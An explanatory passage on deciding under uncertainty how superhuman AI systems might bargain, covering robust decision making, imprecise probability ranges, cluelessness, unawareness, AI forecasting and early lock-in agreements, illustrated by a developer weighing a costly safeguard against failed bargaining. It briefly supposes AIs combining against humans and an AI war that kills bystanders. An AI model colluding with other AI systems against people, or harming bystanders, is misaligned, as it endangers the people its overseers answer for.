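Impossibility theorems limit what negotiators can achieve, however intelligent they are. For example, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a limit on bargaining when each side's valuation is private, which negotiators can escape only by changing the conditions the theorem assumes.

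Both kinds of result help test claims that superhuman minds must fail or must succeed. They are much less useful for predicting what will happen between those limits. Tsiolkovsky's calculations did not show that anyone would pay for a rocket, and the FairBot proof doesn't show that AIs will want to read each other's programs or let others read theirs.

### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* starts with a plan, whereas analysts usually try to agree on the probabilities before looking for the best plan. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method at RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the futures where it does badly have in common, then try to improve it. Water managers have used the method to plan for the Colorado River, where they can't confidently predict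 rainfall or demand.

Suppose a developer can add a safeguard to its AI that makes failed bargaining less harmful. It costs 2 units whether or not the AI ever needs it. These invented numbers give the final results:

| | Bargaining succeeds | Bargaining fails |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 100 | 20 |
| With the safeguard | 98 | 78 |

If p is the chance of failure, the average gain from the safeguard is

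58p − 2(1 − p) = 60p − 2.

This is positive when p is above 1/30, or about 3.3%, so the developer only needs to ask whether there is a good case for a lower figure.

Analysts who use this method often compare plans by *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best alternative. The developer's largest regret is 2 units with the safeguard and 58 without it. These figures seem to favour the safeguard, but they would be the same if the chance of failure were one in a million, so regret can't be the only consideration.

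The results also depend on which futures the analysts put into the model. So far, the example assumes that the safeguard has no effect on whether bargaining fails. But as with safe Pareto improvements, Alice may demand more if a clash will do less damage. Suppose the chance of failure is 5% without the safeguard, which gives an average result of 96. If the safeguard raises that chance to 10%, the average is still 96, and the benefit disappears. Simulating a million futures would not reveal this problem if none of them let Alice react.

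### Ranges of probability

The developer might be unable to give a single number for p. Suppose its analysts think that bargaining will fail only if both AIs bind themselves too early and their demands then clash. They put the chance of the first at 10–80%, and the chance of the second, given the first, at 10–50%. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range of 1–40%.

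An *imprecise probability* is a range like this, used instead of a single number. It represents a set of probability assignments that the analysts can't choose between on the evidence they have. Under the usual decision rule, one option is clearly better only if it has a higher expected value under every assignment in the set. Here, the gain from the safeguard runs from −1.4 units at 1% to 22 units at 40%, so neither option is clearly better.

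Suppose experiments show that the chance of binding too early is at least 50%. The range for p becomes 5–40%, the gain is between 1 and 22 units, and the developer should buy the safeguard. If the experiments had instead shown that this chance was at most 40%, the range for p would have been 1–20%. That range is much narrower, but it includes values on both sides of the 3.3% threshold, so the decision would have remained open. The most useful research is research that could move the whole range to one side of the threshold, even if other research would reduce uncertainty more.

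An unsettled choice is different from indifference. If the developer thought the two options were exactly equal, any discount on the safeguard would settle the choice. But with a range of 1–40%, cutting the price from 2 units to 1.5 still leaves a possible loss of 0.9 units, so the choice remains unsettled.

### The precise Bayesian's reply

A precise Bayesian, who gives every possibility a single probability, will point out that the developer has to decide whether to include the safeguard. Nate Soares has argued that every decision is a kind of bet. If the developer leaves out the safeguard to save money, it is acting as if failure were less than 3.3% likely, even if it states only a range of probabilities.

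The Bayesian can also ask how much weight the developer gives each end of the range. If the developer splits its confidence between 1% and 40%, the average is above 3.3% unless the 40% figure gets less than about 6% of the weight. Most people who thought both figures were reasonable would give the higher one more than that, and so would buy the safeguard.

Defenders of ranges answer that these weights are as arbitrary as the single number they were meant to replace. They add that having to choose doesn't reveal a hidden probability, because the developer can choose for other reasons. If failed bargaining could mean a war that kills bystanders, the developer might buy the safeguard because it thinks it has a duty not to expose them to that risk, without committing to any particular value of p.

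The Bayesian's best objection is that the ends of a range are arbitrary. In this example, the decision depends on whether the lower end is above or below 3.3%, and few analysts could defend choosing 4% over 3%. The range still involves guesswork, but it shows which guess matters. A Bayesian could learn the same thing by trying different values of p, so the two methods may differ in practice only when no further evidence is available.

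### Effects we can't weigh and possibilities we haven't imagined

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of being *clueless* about the long-run effects of an action. Helping a stranger across the road might change who they meet, and eventually which people are born. But we have no more reason to expect these changes to be bad than good, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. Greaves is more concerned about cases in which we have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects and can't say how they balance.

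Helping AIs to bargain better might prevent a war between them that would also kill humans. But it might also make it easier for them to combine against humans, who would then have no rival AI to turn to. Nobody has a good way to weigh these effects, so a range for the overall benefit might include both large gains and large losses. A Bayesian would still try to estimate the average benefit, and would act on even a slight advantage.

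*Unawareness* is a deeper problem, because a range of probabilities covers only the possibilities someone has thought of. Nothing in bargaining theory suggested prompt injection, and superhuman negotiators could have many other tactics nobody has imagined.

Bayesians usually account for unimagined cases by setting aside some probability for "something else". Suppose the developer gives this 10%, and thinks that in the other 90% of cases, the chance of failure is 5%. The safeguard gains an average of 1 unit in those 90% of cases, which adds 0.9 to its expected value, so it is worthwhile unless it does more than 9 units of harm, on average, in the cases nobody has imagined. If the chance of failure were 20%, the harm would have to exceed 90 units. This calculation gives the safety margin, but the developer has no obvious way to estimate the harm itself.

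### Leaving the question to wiser minds

Since the problem is so difficult, perhaps people should leave it to their successors, including the AIs. A superintelligence presumably won't need humans to tell it how to bargain. Better forecasters do see further ahead. In one large forecasting project, superforecasters' predictions about events 300 days away were more accurate than other participants' predictions about events 100 days away, according to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*

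AI systems are already good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares the two groups on a standard set of questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

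But deciding whether to buy the safeguard requires a *conditional* forecast of what would happen if the developer bought it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems have presumably improved since, but they have had no more feedback than we have about how superhuman minds bargain.

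DiGiovanni raised the stronger objection to waiting, which is that people may make bad commitments on an early AI's behalf before anyone is wise enough to choose well. A developer might also train bargaining habits into its systems without thinking about them. And some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of becoming dominant. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose each country values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units (√(10,000 × 1) = 100), so an agreement to take 5,000 each is far better for both.

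If the powers wait until one has a 99% chance of winning, that power won't accept less than about 9,120 units (10,000^0.99). Once it has won, it has no selfish reason to share. But the example depends heavily on the powers' attitudes to risk. If each simply wanted as many units as possible, the gamble at even odds would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an equal split. The powers would also have to enforce the deal, and Forethought expects resource-sharing between great powers to be the least tractable of the early agreements it considers.

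Early deals can also lock in mistakes. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can sign away, and letting a later AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. Governments could also agree to review a deal after a fixed period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years.

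Suppose the developer can buy the safeguard now or wait until it learns whether the true chance of failed bargaining is 1% or 40%, which it considers equally likely. Buying now gains it 10.3 units on average. Waiting gains it 22 units if the chance is 40% and nothing if it is 1%, for an average of 11. Waiting is therefore better by 0.7 units if the safeguard is certain to remain available. If the chance of losing the opportunity is more than about 6%, the developer should buy now.

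That chance is easier to estimate than how superhuman minds would bargain. It depends on things such as when the developer will finish training its system, and forecasters can get feedback on questions like that.
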